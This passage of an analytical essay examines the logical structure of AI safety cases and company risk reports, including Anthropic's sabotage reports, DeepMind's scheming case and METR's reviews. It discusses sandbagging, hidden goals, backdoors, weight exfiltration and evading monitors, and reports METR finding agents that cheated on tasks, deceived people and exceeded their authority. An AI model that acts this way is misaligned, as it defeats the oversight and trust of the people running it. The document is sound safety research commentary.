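Goemans and colleagues wanted to spell out the reasoning developers already relied on when they cited test results as evidence of safety. The top claim of their template is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also include claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about loss of human control.

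The top claim has the two branches described earlier. The developer tests the model against conventional attacks, and for novel attacks relies on monitoring, revising the safety case and, if necessary, taking the model offline.

The conventional branch then lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The worry is that the AI system would make this person as effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

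Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. They think a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern under other risk models. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. A system with uneven abilities could fail at a simple attack and still help with a more sophisticated one.

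The next step replaces the risk model with proxy tasks. In "capture the flag" exercises, the AI model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether it can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass marks, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices would do without the AI model's help.

Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that they drew out the model's full capability. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways this could fail: the evaluators might not try hard enough, or the model might deliberately underperform (sandbag). For the most demanding risk models, trying hard enough means giving the model tools and scaffolding, fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of success, and continuing until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement.

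For one risk model tested in one way, the top claim rests on at least 13 assumptions:

| Part of the argument | Assumption | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of attack | Every relevant attack is conventional or novel | none |
| Novel attacks | Monitoring detects them in time | threat intelligence and research reviews |
| | Staff revise the safety case in response | a written protocol |
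| | The developer can and will withdraw the model in time | an emergency protocol |
| Conventional attacks | The list of risk models omits nothing important | earlier research and outside review |
| Proxy tasks | The tasks are good indicators of real attacks | experiments and expert judgment |
| | The pass marks match real attackers' skills | experiments and expert judgment |
| | Nothing else about the tasks matters | none |
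| Testing | The test methods cover the ways attackers would use the model | expert judgment |
| | The model scored below the pass marks | test results and independent review |
| Full capability | The evaluators tried hard enough | records, audits and fine-tuning |
| | The model did not sandbag | fine-tuning |
| | Nothing else hid its abilities | none |

The argument is purely conjunctive, so each of the 13 assumptions is a breaking set by itself and therefore a single point of failure. With ten risk models, each needing its own tasks and tests, the list could grow to 85. Some of these assumptions would probably be true or false together, since a model that sandbags in one test may well sandbag in the others. This helps a conjunctive argument because it leaves fewer separate ways to fail.

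Goemans and colleagues write that their two sets of tasks are adequate if failing "in either task suite" shows that the risk model is of no concern. That works if an attacker needs help with both discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, because a model that fails at one is then safe enough. But elsewhere they describe the worry as an attacker "discovering or exploiting" vulnerabilities. An attacker could look up a published vulnerability and ask for help only with exploiting it, so the cautious reading is that the model must fail both sets.

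Fine-tuning serves as evidence both that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model did not sandbag. Both uses are undermined if the fine-tuning examples are poor, because the model may then not reveal abilities that an attacker with better data could draw out. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that existing models were very unlikely to sandbag and that sandbagging mattered less in a safety case about misuse. Attitudes have since become stricter, and in 2026 the external reviewers of DeepMind's case counted the lack of proof against sandbagging as a gap.

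If a model passes the proxy tasks, the template contains no other argument that the model is safe. A developer could add one by arguing that safeguards will block the model from helping with the attack, even if it is able to. The eight assumptions about tasks, testing and full capability would then no longer be single points of failure, because a false one would defeat the argument only if the safeguards also failed. The other five, which concern the novel attacks and the completeness of the lists, would still be single points of failure, because better safeguards against a listed attack do not make the list complete.

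### The assumption that nothing is missing

A safety argument that works through a list of threats also depends on the list being complete. Goemans and colleagues include completeness claims at almost every level of their template, and call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. They assume three of these claims without giving evidence.

They consider one of the three, that every attack is conventional or novel, logically true because the two are opposites, but their definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel attack uses "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional would close the gap, but the monitoring would then also have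 to cover these techniques.

Even if the list is complete, acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If each of ten pathways carries slightly less than the maximum acceptable risk, the total could be almost ten times the maximum. Goemans and colleagues include this problem in the completeness claim for the larger safety case, which has to show that it covers every major type of risk and that the combined risk is acceptable. Later, in an example that divides cyber risk into risk models, they simply assume that the combined risk is acceptable.

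Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, the group that looks for ways to cause harm, will inevitably miss some of them. Instead, they ask the developer to show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers and with the AI systems themselves. This is a weaker assumption than that the red team's list is complete, and a margin of safety can support it. If a model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task, the red team can overlook some clever scaffolding without invalidating the conclusion. But a margin on one task gives little protection against a different kind of harm that nobody tested for.

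Completeness is also a problem inside their trustworthiness argument. They consider an agent watched by several other models and list five reasons why all of them might fail at once:

- They make similar mistakes.
- The agent finds a way around all of its watchers.
- A user's *jailbreak*, an input that defeats a model's safety training, affects them all.
- Somebody has trained them to misbehave when they see a secret trigger.
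- They are all pretending to be aligned and waiting for an opportunity.

The developer has to rule out every item, and Clymer and colleagues call the list "likely incomplete". This is one reason they rate the argument as only moderate. An alternative within a pathway can thus contain its own conjunction, which also assumes that its list of items is complete.

Clymer and colleagues' final step covers interactions between subsystems, because even a complete list of subsystems would miss what they could do together. For example, many AI systems might try to escape at once and overwhelm the staff. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working. Systems that could not develop a bioweapon individually might do so by pooling their knowledge. Clymer and colleagues say that this list of interactions is not comprehensive either.

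Having several independent arguments that a pathway is closed can greatly reduce doubt about that pathway, but not doubt about whether the list of pathways is complete. Suppose a developer lists ten pathways and, for each one, has three independent arguments that it is closed, with 90% confidence in each argument. Confidence that all ten are closed is about 99%. If the developer is also 90% confident that the list is complete, confidence in the whole argument is 89%, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining doubt is about the list's completeness. With only one argument for each pathway, confidence in the whole argument would be 31%.

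One way to check a safety case's list of routes to harm is to have other people write their own. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* did this and found several routes to severe harm at Google that would not require a model to have stealth or situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to those that serve customers. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass and a colleague approves the change. Under ordinary variations in load, the new settings cause a chain of failures that takes down the systems of hospitals and airlines using Google's cloud.

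Whether this is a gap in DeepMind's case depends on the wording of the top claim. In the diagram, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text repeatedly limits the argument to harm through scheming. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments about the other pathways. Narrowing the claim is easier and makes the completeness assumption more plausible, but it does not address the excluded pathways, which another safety case would still have to cover.

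Barrett and colleagues add an easily overlooked risk pathway, an attack on the assurance process itself. They also want authors to identify "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are strictly false but true enough for the decision. "We have identified all risk pathways" is a natural candidate. A team is unlikely to have identified every pathway, so what matters is whether the missing ones could add enough risk to change the decision.

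### What the diagrams show and hide

Clymer and colleagues draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, while Goemans and colleagues use a simpler system called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Both notations leave the reader to work out whether a claim needs all of its subclaims or only one. According to *Assurance 2.0*, some early users drew lines between claims only to show how they had divided the case into parts, without implying a logical relationship. Modern users do intend a logical relationship, but they may mean either that the subclaims prove the claim or only that they suggest it.

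In the cyber template, a claim depends on every branch beneath it, so adding a branch creates another way for the argument to fail. A diagram with many branches is easy to misread because ten branches under a claim can look like ten separate supports, where losing one hardly matters.

Authors may also leave out the assumptions that matter most. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which influenced the cyber template, explains that outlines often omit side claims to save space, although a real safety case would have to state and justify them. Completeness assumptions are side claims, so a shortened diagram may show every branch but not the assumption that there are no others.

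When calculating probabilities, Clymer and colleagues treat vertical connections as conjunctive and horizontal ones as disjunctive. But authors commonly draw subclaims side by side even when the argument needs all of them, as it does for Clymer and colleagues' own list of unacceptable outcomes. For two such subclaims, independent and each held with 90% confidence, the rule gives 99% when the right answer is 81%.

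Authors can avoid the ambiguity by writing the alternatives into a claim. Herd and colleagues propose a more systematic solution. Goal Structuring Notation already has boxes for describing the strategy that connects a claim to its subclaims, and they would assign each strategy to a defined category, such as conjunctive or disjunctive. For example, a claim that a system is safe might need both correct functioning and fault tolerance, or it might rest on an effective fallback, and readers could see from the category which kind of argument was intended.

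By contrast, guidance for Claims, Arguments, Evidence discourages disjunctive steps, on the grounds that adequate confidence often requires both subclaims. The external reviewers applied this guidance to DeepMind's case, in which a model is safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. They objected that a model with stealth alone might get the information it needs from its prompt, and that a model with situational awareness alone might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They recommended making the argument conjunctive.

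The obvious way to convert it is to argue that the model lacks both abilities. DeepMind's original argument had four breaking sets with two assumptions each. The new one would have three single points of failure: that the model lacks stealth, that it lacks situational awareness, and that severe harm requires at least one of the two. Its premise about severe harm is weaker and so easier to defend, even though the argument looks more fragile. The original needs at least one of the two abilities to be indispensable on its own, and the reviewers gave reasons to doubt that either is. An argument with fewer alternatives can be better if its assumptions are more likely to be true.

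The converted argument still would not cover the coding agent that accidentally caused an outage, because that pathway requires neither ability. Changing "or" to "and" can fix the reasoning only for pathways the argument already lists.

### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins et al. argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the practice. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify using safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins et al. argue that this justification fails if the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries do not carry over to AI.

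One of their examples comes from the cyber template, where the claim about novel attacks rests directly on three kinds of evidence, without an argument explaining why that evidence is enough. The complaint is fair, since a written emergency protocol does not show that anyone could carry it out before an attack did serious damage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* had already provided a repair, the seven-day argument, which is easier to check but adds a side claim that also has to be true.

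Feakins and colleagues also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its circumstances. A fixed standard does preserve the assumptions about possible pathways that were made when it was written. The objection has less force against Clymer and colleagues' other suggestion, that an independent team write a "risk case" to be read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. But that history does not show that the two would work badly together, and the external review of DeepMind's safety case found missing pathways by doing something very similar.

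As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues offer a diagram covering deceptive alignment and capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they say are only two of many hazards. The argument is conjunctive across hazards, as in the 2024 frameworks. Under each hazard, they place controls from development, deployment and the period after deployment. The diagram does not show whether the claim needs all three groups of controls or could still hold without one of them.

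Their written example about weapons capabilities suggests a third possibility. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous information from the training data, so they train the model with human feedback to behave well. Because that training is imperfect, they add another method to reduce the remaining risk, and somebody then decides whether to accept what is left. No single measure closes the pathway, and losing one increases the risk without necessarily making it unacceptable. Whether the argument is conjunctive depends on how much risk is acceptable. If any two of the three measures would keep the risk acceptable, the argument is "two out of three". If the risk is barely acceptable with all three, every measure is a single point of failure.

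None of the other 2026 proposals replies directly to the criticism, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published two months earlier, argues for departing from traditional safety cases, which rely on clear specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of modern AI discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that build on it. Since there is often no agreed right answer to test against, developers may have to argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. This argument is also conjunctive, because it requires both that the new system is no worse and that the old one was acceptable, and many of the old systems were never formally certified.

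The two positions are largely compatible. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative and formal methods will struggle with AI. Developers can also test a model to discover its abilities while recording the decisions meant to make it safe. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case agree with the engineers that testing a finished model is not enough for such a high-stakes decision, and they also ask for evidence about the development process and the organisation.

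How much this extra evidence would help depends on where it enters the argument. If it only adds requirements, the safety case will have more single points of failure, though it may describe the risks more accurately. It could also provide a separate reason to believe a claim that now depends entirely on tests. For example, filtering information about weapons out of the training data gives some reason to think the model lacks that knowledge, even if evaluators failed to draw out its full capability.

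## What company risk reports depend on

The 2024 frameworks describe arguments that developers might one day make. In October 2025, Anthropic published an argument about two models already in use, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assess the risk of *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting safety research. They conclude that the risk is very low but not completely negligible.

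Company risk reports are called that instead of safety cases because they estimate how much risk there is, without arguing that it meets a level set in advance. The estimate still depends on assumptions, and a reader can ask which of them the conclusion doesn't need.

### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report before publication. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives Anthropic's three general claims about Opus 4:

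- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that persist from one interaction to the next.

These look like three separate reasons to expect no sabotage, since the model would be too clumsy, too easy to read or not inclined to try. Bowman and colleagues find them reassuring but not sufficient, even together, so they also examine nine risk pathways one by one. The argument is conjunctive across these pathways, as in the 2024 frameworks, and METR agreed that a low risk on all nine would mean a low risk of sabotage overall.

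The three claims also depend on one another. Anthropic has to explain why Opus 4 could not have deceived the people who tested its ability to deceive, and part of its explanation is that the model is unreliable at complex tasks. The claim about the model's goals relies heavily on an *alignment assessment*, a set of tests and investigations that look for goals the developers did not intend. This assessment is informative only if the model can't fool it. If Opus 4 had been highly reliable, all three claims would have been weaker.

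METR thought that very expensive software around the model might make Opus 4 reliable at many programming tasks that take an hour or more, which would contradict Anthropic's claim about reliability as worded. But METR judged that reliability on hour-long tasks was still far below what sabotage would require, so a weaker claim would have been enough to support Anthropic's conclusion.

METR's objection to the claim about concealment is more serious. A model might not need complex reasoning to hide a bad aim. Training could teach it to keep quiet about the aim, or to recognize a test, without writing anything down. Anthropic's claim covers only complex tasks, so it does not rule out these simple habits, which could be enough to make the alignment assessment unreliable. METR therefore only "mostly agreed" with the claims about concealment and goals. It accepted the overall conclusion because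 of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The review also exposed a doubtful factual assumption. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

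METR also asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Anthropic had given several reasons for each claim without saying how much each one mattered, so readers could not work out the breaking sets.

### Whether the Opus 4.6 claims can stand alone

In early 2026, Anthropic made a longer argument about a more capable model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 contains four general claims, which Anthropic numbers in this order:

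- **P**, prior expectations: Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
- **F**, findings: the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- **H**, no hiding: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
- **L**, limits: Opus 4.6 is so limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning that it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

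These goals are *coherent*, meaning that a model would pursue them consistently across many situations. Anthropic separately considers bad behaviour that appears only in unusual contexts, and admits that its argument against this possibility is weaker.

One natural reading is that F needs H, because finding nothing means little if the model could have hidden what the assessors were looking for, while P and L might each be enough alone. The argument would then be

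P ∨ (F ∧ H) ∨ L.

Anthropic's text supports this reading for F and H. F is only a claim about what the assessment found, so it would still be true if Opus 4.6 had fooled its evaluators in every test. Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may recognize when it is being tested and behave differently.

The text contradicts the reading on P. Anthropic writes that none of P, F and H is enough to rule out dangerous coherent goals. P relies on experience with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without reporting signs of such goals. That experience is reassuring only if models with dangerous goals tend to show signs of them. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle behave well for many months because it could not risk being caught, but thinks this very unlikely to happen without earlier, clumsier failures.

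Some evidence for P doesn't depend on a model revealing its misalignment. Anthropic says that its training tasks are mostly too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. Its researchers have also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. Most of those experiments used weaker models, so they are only modest evidence about Opus 4.6.

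L cannot stand alone either, because its wording already includes the safeguards. A model with poor long-term planning could still do harm if nobody was watching. Anthropic also says that this part of its argument doesn't directly address simple misbehaviour spread over many occasions, such as doing slightly worse work on safety research. If S stands for "the safeguards work", the most that the text could support is

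P ∨ (F ∧ H) ∨ (L ∧ S).

Anthropic does not regard each line of argument as enough on its own. It writes that the expectations from before training, the alignment findings, the safeguards and the evidence about capabilities are all "load-bearing for most risk pathways", and that a substantial change to any of them could increase the risk substantially. That sounds conjunctive, but a risk can increase substantially and still be acceptable, so whether the argument needs all four depends on how much risk the reader will accept.

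Suppose, for illustration, that training gives a model dangerous goals 5% of the time, the assessment misses such goals 10% of the time, and the safeguards fail against such a model 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of all three, judged in advance, is 1 in 2,000. If a critic then discredits one line of argument, the assessor has to assume that the assessment always misses dangerous goals, that the safeguards always fail, or that training produces dangerous goals half the time. Any one of these changes raises the risk to 1 in 200, and any two raise it to 1 in 20.

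| Highest acceptable risk | What the argument can lose | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | nothing | conjunctive |
| 1 in 100 | any one line | two out of three |
| 1 in 10 | any two lines | disjunctive |

The evidence is the same in every row. Anthropic calls the risk "very low" without giving a number, so a reader can't tell which row applies.

### Evidence that several claims share

The three lines are also less independent than was assumed for the invented numbers. H and L both draw on a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when the model could not reason in writing. Anthropic concludes that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught, though it admits that the test is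 not strong evidence, because it had no human scores for comparison and did not fine-tune the model to do better. A second test checked whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic put no weight on the results because it had not managed to draw out the model's full ability.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic privately disclosed methodological problems with its SHADE-Arena experiments. The true scores were probably lower than the published ones. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

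The argument is also partly circular. A model with dangerous goals would have a reason to sandbag on a test of its ability to sabotage. Anthropic considers sandbagging unlikely for the reasons it gives under P, so the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not carry out sabotage depends partly on the assumption that it has no dangerous goals. P has enough separate support that the argument is not completely circular, but a reader who rejects P should also have less confidence in H and L. METR's suggestion of fine-tuning models to hide misaligned reasoning would help, because researchers could then measure the ability without relying on the model's cooperation.

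Trust in Opus 4.5 is another shared assumption, and Anthropic uses that model in all three lines of argument:

- For P, Opus 4.5 is the earlier model whose good record Anthropic cites. It also rated the training environments for how much they might reward power-seeking, and gave none of those it managed to rate more than 18 points out of 100.
- For F, Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models carried out or scored parts of the alignment assessment.
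- For S, Opus 4.5 monitored a sample of the coding work that Claude did inside Anthropic, and reviewed proposed changes to shared code.

If Opus 4.5 had an important blind spot, it might have missed bad incentives in training, bad behaviour in the assessment and bad actions at work. Anthropic's main protection against this is human review. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings and did not find many important cases that the AI scorers had missed. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews and have people check them. The human checks are probably more valuable than the extra models, since Kohli's panel of AI judges from seven developers still made many of the same mistakes.

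### How the pathways use the claims

Anthropic considers eight pathways for Opus 4.6. The pilot report also included a pathway about leaks that damage the developer, which Anthropic has dropped. For each of the eight, it rates how much reassurance comes from the model's lack of inclination to do the harm and how much comes from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Pathway | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and similar safeguards |
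|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, many times | strong | weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | moderate | moderate |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models to use | moderate | moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | strong | moderate |
| Copying a model's weights to an outside server and operating there | moderate | moderate |
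| Running unmonitored on Anthropic's own systems | moderate | weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | moderate | moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | strong | weak |

No pathway has two "strong" ratings. Where the model's lack of inclination is rated strong and the monitoring weak, the argument nearly has a single point of failure. The clearest case is deliberately bad research, because each act would be simple and might look like an ordinary mistake, so a monitor would have little to detect. Anthropic also notes that people are still involved in every critical stage of its safety research, but it rates this as weak reassurance and expects it to weaken further as the company automates more of the work.

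METR's verdicts follow the same pattern. It agreed with Anthropic about five pathways but only "mostly agreed" about the other three, the ones rated "strong" for lack of inclination. METR explains that Anthropic's case on these three relies on an alignment assessment that was not sensitive enough to give strong assurance. The argument therefore depends most on H where the table gives a "strong" rating.

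The ratings also don't fully reflect the role of capability limits. The pathway in which Opus 4.6 runs unmonitored on Anthropic's systems has the weakest pair of ratings in the table, and the only other factor Anthropic lists, that staff might notice unusual use of computing power, is weak too. Yet METR agreed that this pathway contributes little risk, probably because Anthropic considers the necessary actions highly complex and thinks Opus 4.6 would make mistakes that somebody would notice. Anthropic lists capability limits in the table only where they stop the model directly. More often, they support the argument indirectly, by making Anthropic confident that a simple monitor or a standard assessment will be good enough.

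The assumption that the model has limited capability supports both the claim that the assessment would have found dangerous goals and the claim that "relatively modest" safeguards would contain a model that had them. It is therefore a shared assumption, much like E, the assumption that tests reveal a model's real behaviour.

### Thirteen load-bearing claims

Anthropic ends its argument about Opus 4.6 with a table of 13 claims that the argument depends on, each paired with a discovery that would cast doubt on it. The table is meant to show when the argument would stop applying to a later model.

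Six of the claims concern the alignment assessment and whether a model could undermine it. One of these is that the assessment methods can find dangerous goals in models no more capable than Opus 4.6. A study in which such a model evaded all the methods would call this into question. Other claims concern the safeguards, and there would be clear reason to doubt that these were still adequate if a later model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena. The remaining claims include that no major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions and that progress is gradual, with no dramatic jump in any single release.

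If the falsity of any one of these claims would change the conclusion, the argument has 13 single points of failure. Anthropic says only that discovering one to be false would create doubt "in the absence of further investigation and evidence". Some doubts would be easy to resolve. For instance, when Anthropic fine-tunes a new model, it can repeat part of the assessment and may find that the old argument still applies. The falsity of any of the 13 claims is best understood as a reason for Anthropic to reassess the argument, though some of the claims may turn out to be real breaking sets.

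METR thought the list was missing a claim that Anthropic had included in 2025, which was that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. If one does, Opus 4.6 might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, and the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker. Anthropic's list already included a matching claim about governments. An assumption can evidently be left out of a later version of a published argument that still needs it.

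### Why METR accepted conclusions it thought poorly supported

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with P, F and L, although it had significant complaints about the evidence for L. Its verdict on H was "uncertain" because the evidence as a whole was not convincing.

METR had seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways that the alignment assessment missed. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It had not checked the two models in the same way, however. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not take this as a strong sign of dangerous goals, but an assessment that missed this behaviour might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

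F without H gives little evidence about the model's goals, so METR must have another basis for agreeing with the conclusion. P and the combination of L and S may be enough to support it without F and H. METR itself points to evidence from outside the argument, writing that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability.

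Evidence from real use amounts to a fourth line of argument, and it fills a gap in the others because it doesn't depend on whether the tests were realistic. It still depends on misbehaviour becoming visible, so it is of little help against a model that holds off misbehaving for long enough. It also cannot support the decision to release the model, because Anthropic could not have cited weeks of uneventful public use when it was making that decision.

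METR was not fully independent of Anthropic, which could veto publication of the 2026 review, although METR reports that the publication process led it to reword only one minor point. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report and reached the same overall conclusion in both reviews. METR (2026) advises readers to rely on its review of the earlier version, which Anthropic wrote before responding to criticism.

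METR's next review showed even more clearly that a conclusion can be believable when the argument for it is weak. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 discusses the same kind of sabotage and adds a second threat, that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this second threat was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not establish this. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

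METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR had a better argument for the same claim, but someone who reads only its verdict could easily think it approved of Anthropic's.

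Such reviews are becoming routine. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has sections on what risk reports should contain and on external review.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to Akerman's *CEO Perspective*, METR organized the report under three headings. "Means" covers the agents' abilities, "motive" covers the actions they attempted, and "opportunity" covers whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

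In a detective story, the culprit needs all three, and a suspect who lacks any one is innocent. If the same is true of AI agents, harm is conjunctive and safety is disjunctive:

safe if no means ∨ no motive ∨ no opportunity.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR therefore could not rule out a small rogue deployment by arguing that the agents lacked the means or the motive.

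METR still had reason to be reassured about a large rogue deployment, because it found that the agents could not hide one from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This finding belongs under both means and opportunity, because an agent's ability to hide depends on who is looking for it. It resembles the combination of L and S in Anthropic's argument and has the same weakness, which is that an active investigation protects the company only if something prompts the company to start one.

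The absence of a bad motive is also not sufficient for safety in general. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents therefore had a motive to complete tasks by improper means but apparently lacked a motive to gain long-term power, and only some pathways require the latter. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic also counts innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which require no bad motive, as a possible cause of catastrophe.

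Finally, the headings of means and opportunity share an assumption. METR gives great weight to the fact that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This makes it harder for an agent to secretly plan a complicated rogue deployment and makes monitoring more likely to work. A new kind of model that could reason at length without writing would therefore weaken the case under both headings.

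METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than reports on one model at its public release. Company-wide assessments also avoid the assumption in single-model reports that the model under review matters most. The company may already be using a stronger model internally.

### What happens as inability arguments fail

The claim that models are too weak to do serious harm has narrowed with each of Anthropic's reports. In the pilot report, Opus 4 was unreliable at almost anything complex that took more than tens of minutes. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably. By then, Anthropic no longer made general unreliability one of its main claims, and argued instead that the model was poor at hiding things and at carrying out complex long-term plans.

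The evidence for inability also weakened. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer help rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. On one test, it made a program run 427 times faster, above the 300-fold threshold set to represent 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that five of the 16 had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic called its case for ruling out this ability more tenuous than for any previous model.

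When an inability argument fails, the developer's other lines of defense can weaken too. In the invented example from earlier, suppose a more capable model can fool the alignment assessment and the safeguards each half the time, instead of 10% of the time. The overall risk rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 80, although neither line has failed completely. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000 without improving the assessment or the safeguards, Anthropic would have to show that its training produces dangerous goals only once in 500 times, instead of once in 20. It would have to rely on P far more than before, at a time when rapid progress makes experience with earlier models less relevant.

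Google DeepMind's scheming case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is even more vulnerable to gains in model capability. It offers two alternative inability arguments, one about stealth and the other about situational awareness. Once a model has both abilities, neither argument holds, and the case contains no evidence about the model's goals or about safeguards that could support the conclusion instead.

Once the inability argument weakens, the safeguards also need better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Three days later, it corrected the text to clarify that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against deliberate attack, not the full system. An argument that relies on this test also depends on the assumption that the other components work.

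In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its Risk Report from that month is about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that is slightly more capable overall. The report covers the same eight pathways as the Opus 4.6 report, but presents the argument more like a calculation.

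In that calculation, Anthropic adds up the expected harm from several sources, including known misalignment, undiscovered misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and misalignment that somebody created deliberately. The total is low only if every source contributes little, so the argument is conjunctive across sources. Within a source, Anthropic multiplies factors such as how likely the misalignment is and how likely the safeguards are to fail. One very low factor can make the product low, so the factors are partial alternatives.

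Anthropic accepts that known misalignment exists, and relies on safeguards and the misalignment's limited severity. For undiscovered misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on the claim that this is very unlikely, because it is only somewhat confident that safeguards would prevent the harm. If such misalignment is more likely than Anthropic claims, this part of the argument has little other support.

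The whole calculation still depends on one inability claim. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. This claim was H, one of the four claims about Opus 4.6, and most of the argument now depends on it. It is not a factor in any of the products, but many of the estimates rely on it because Anthropic often treats not having seen a bad behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is rare. If the models could misbehave without being noticed, the estimates for several sources would become unreliable together.

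thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments on sections of the August report that bear directly on this claim. One concerns training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write what graders like to see. Another concerns a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The first gives a reason to trust the written reasoning less, and the second shows that some agents were working where Anthropic's monitors could not have caught them.

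## Arguments that rest on control and monitoring

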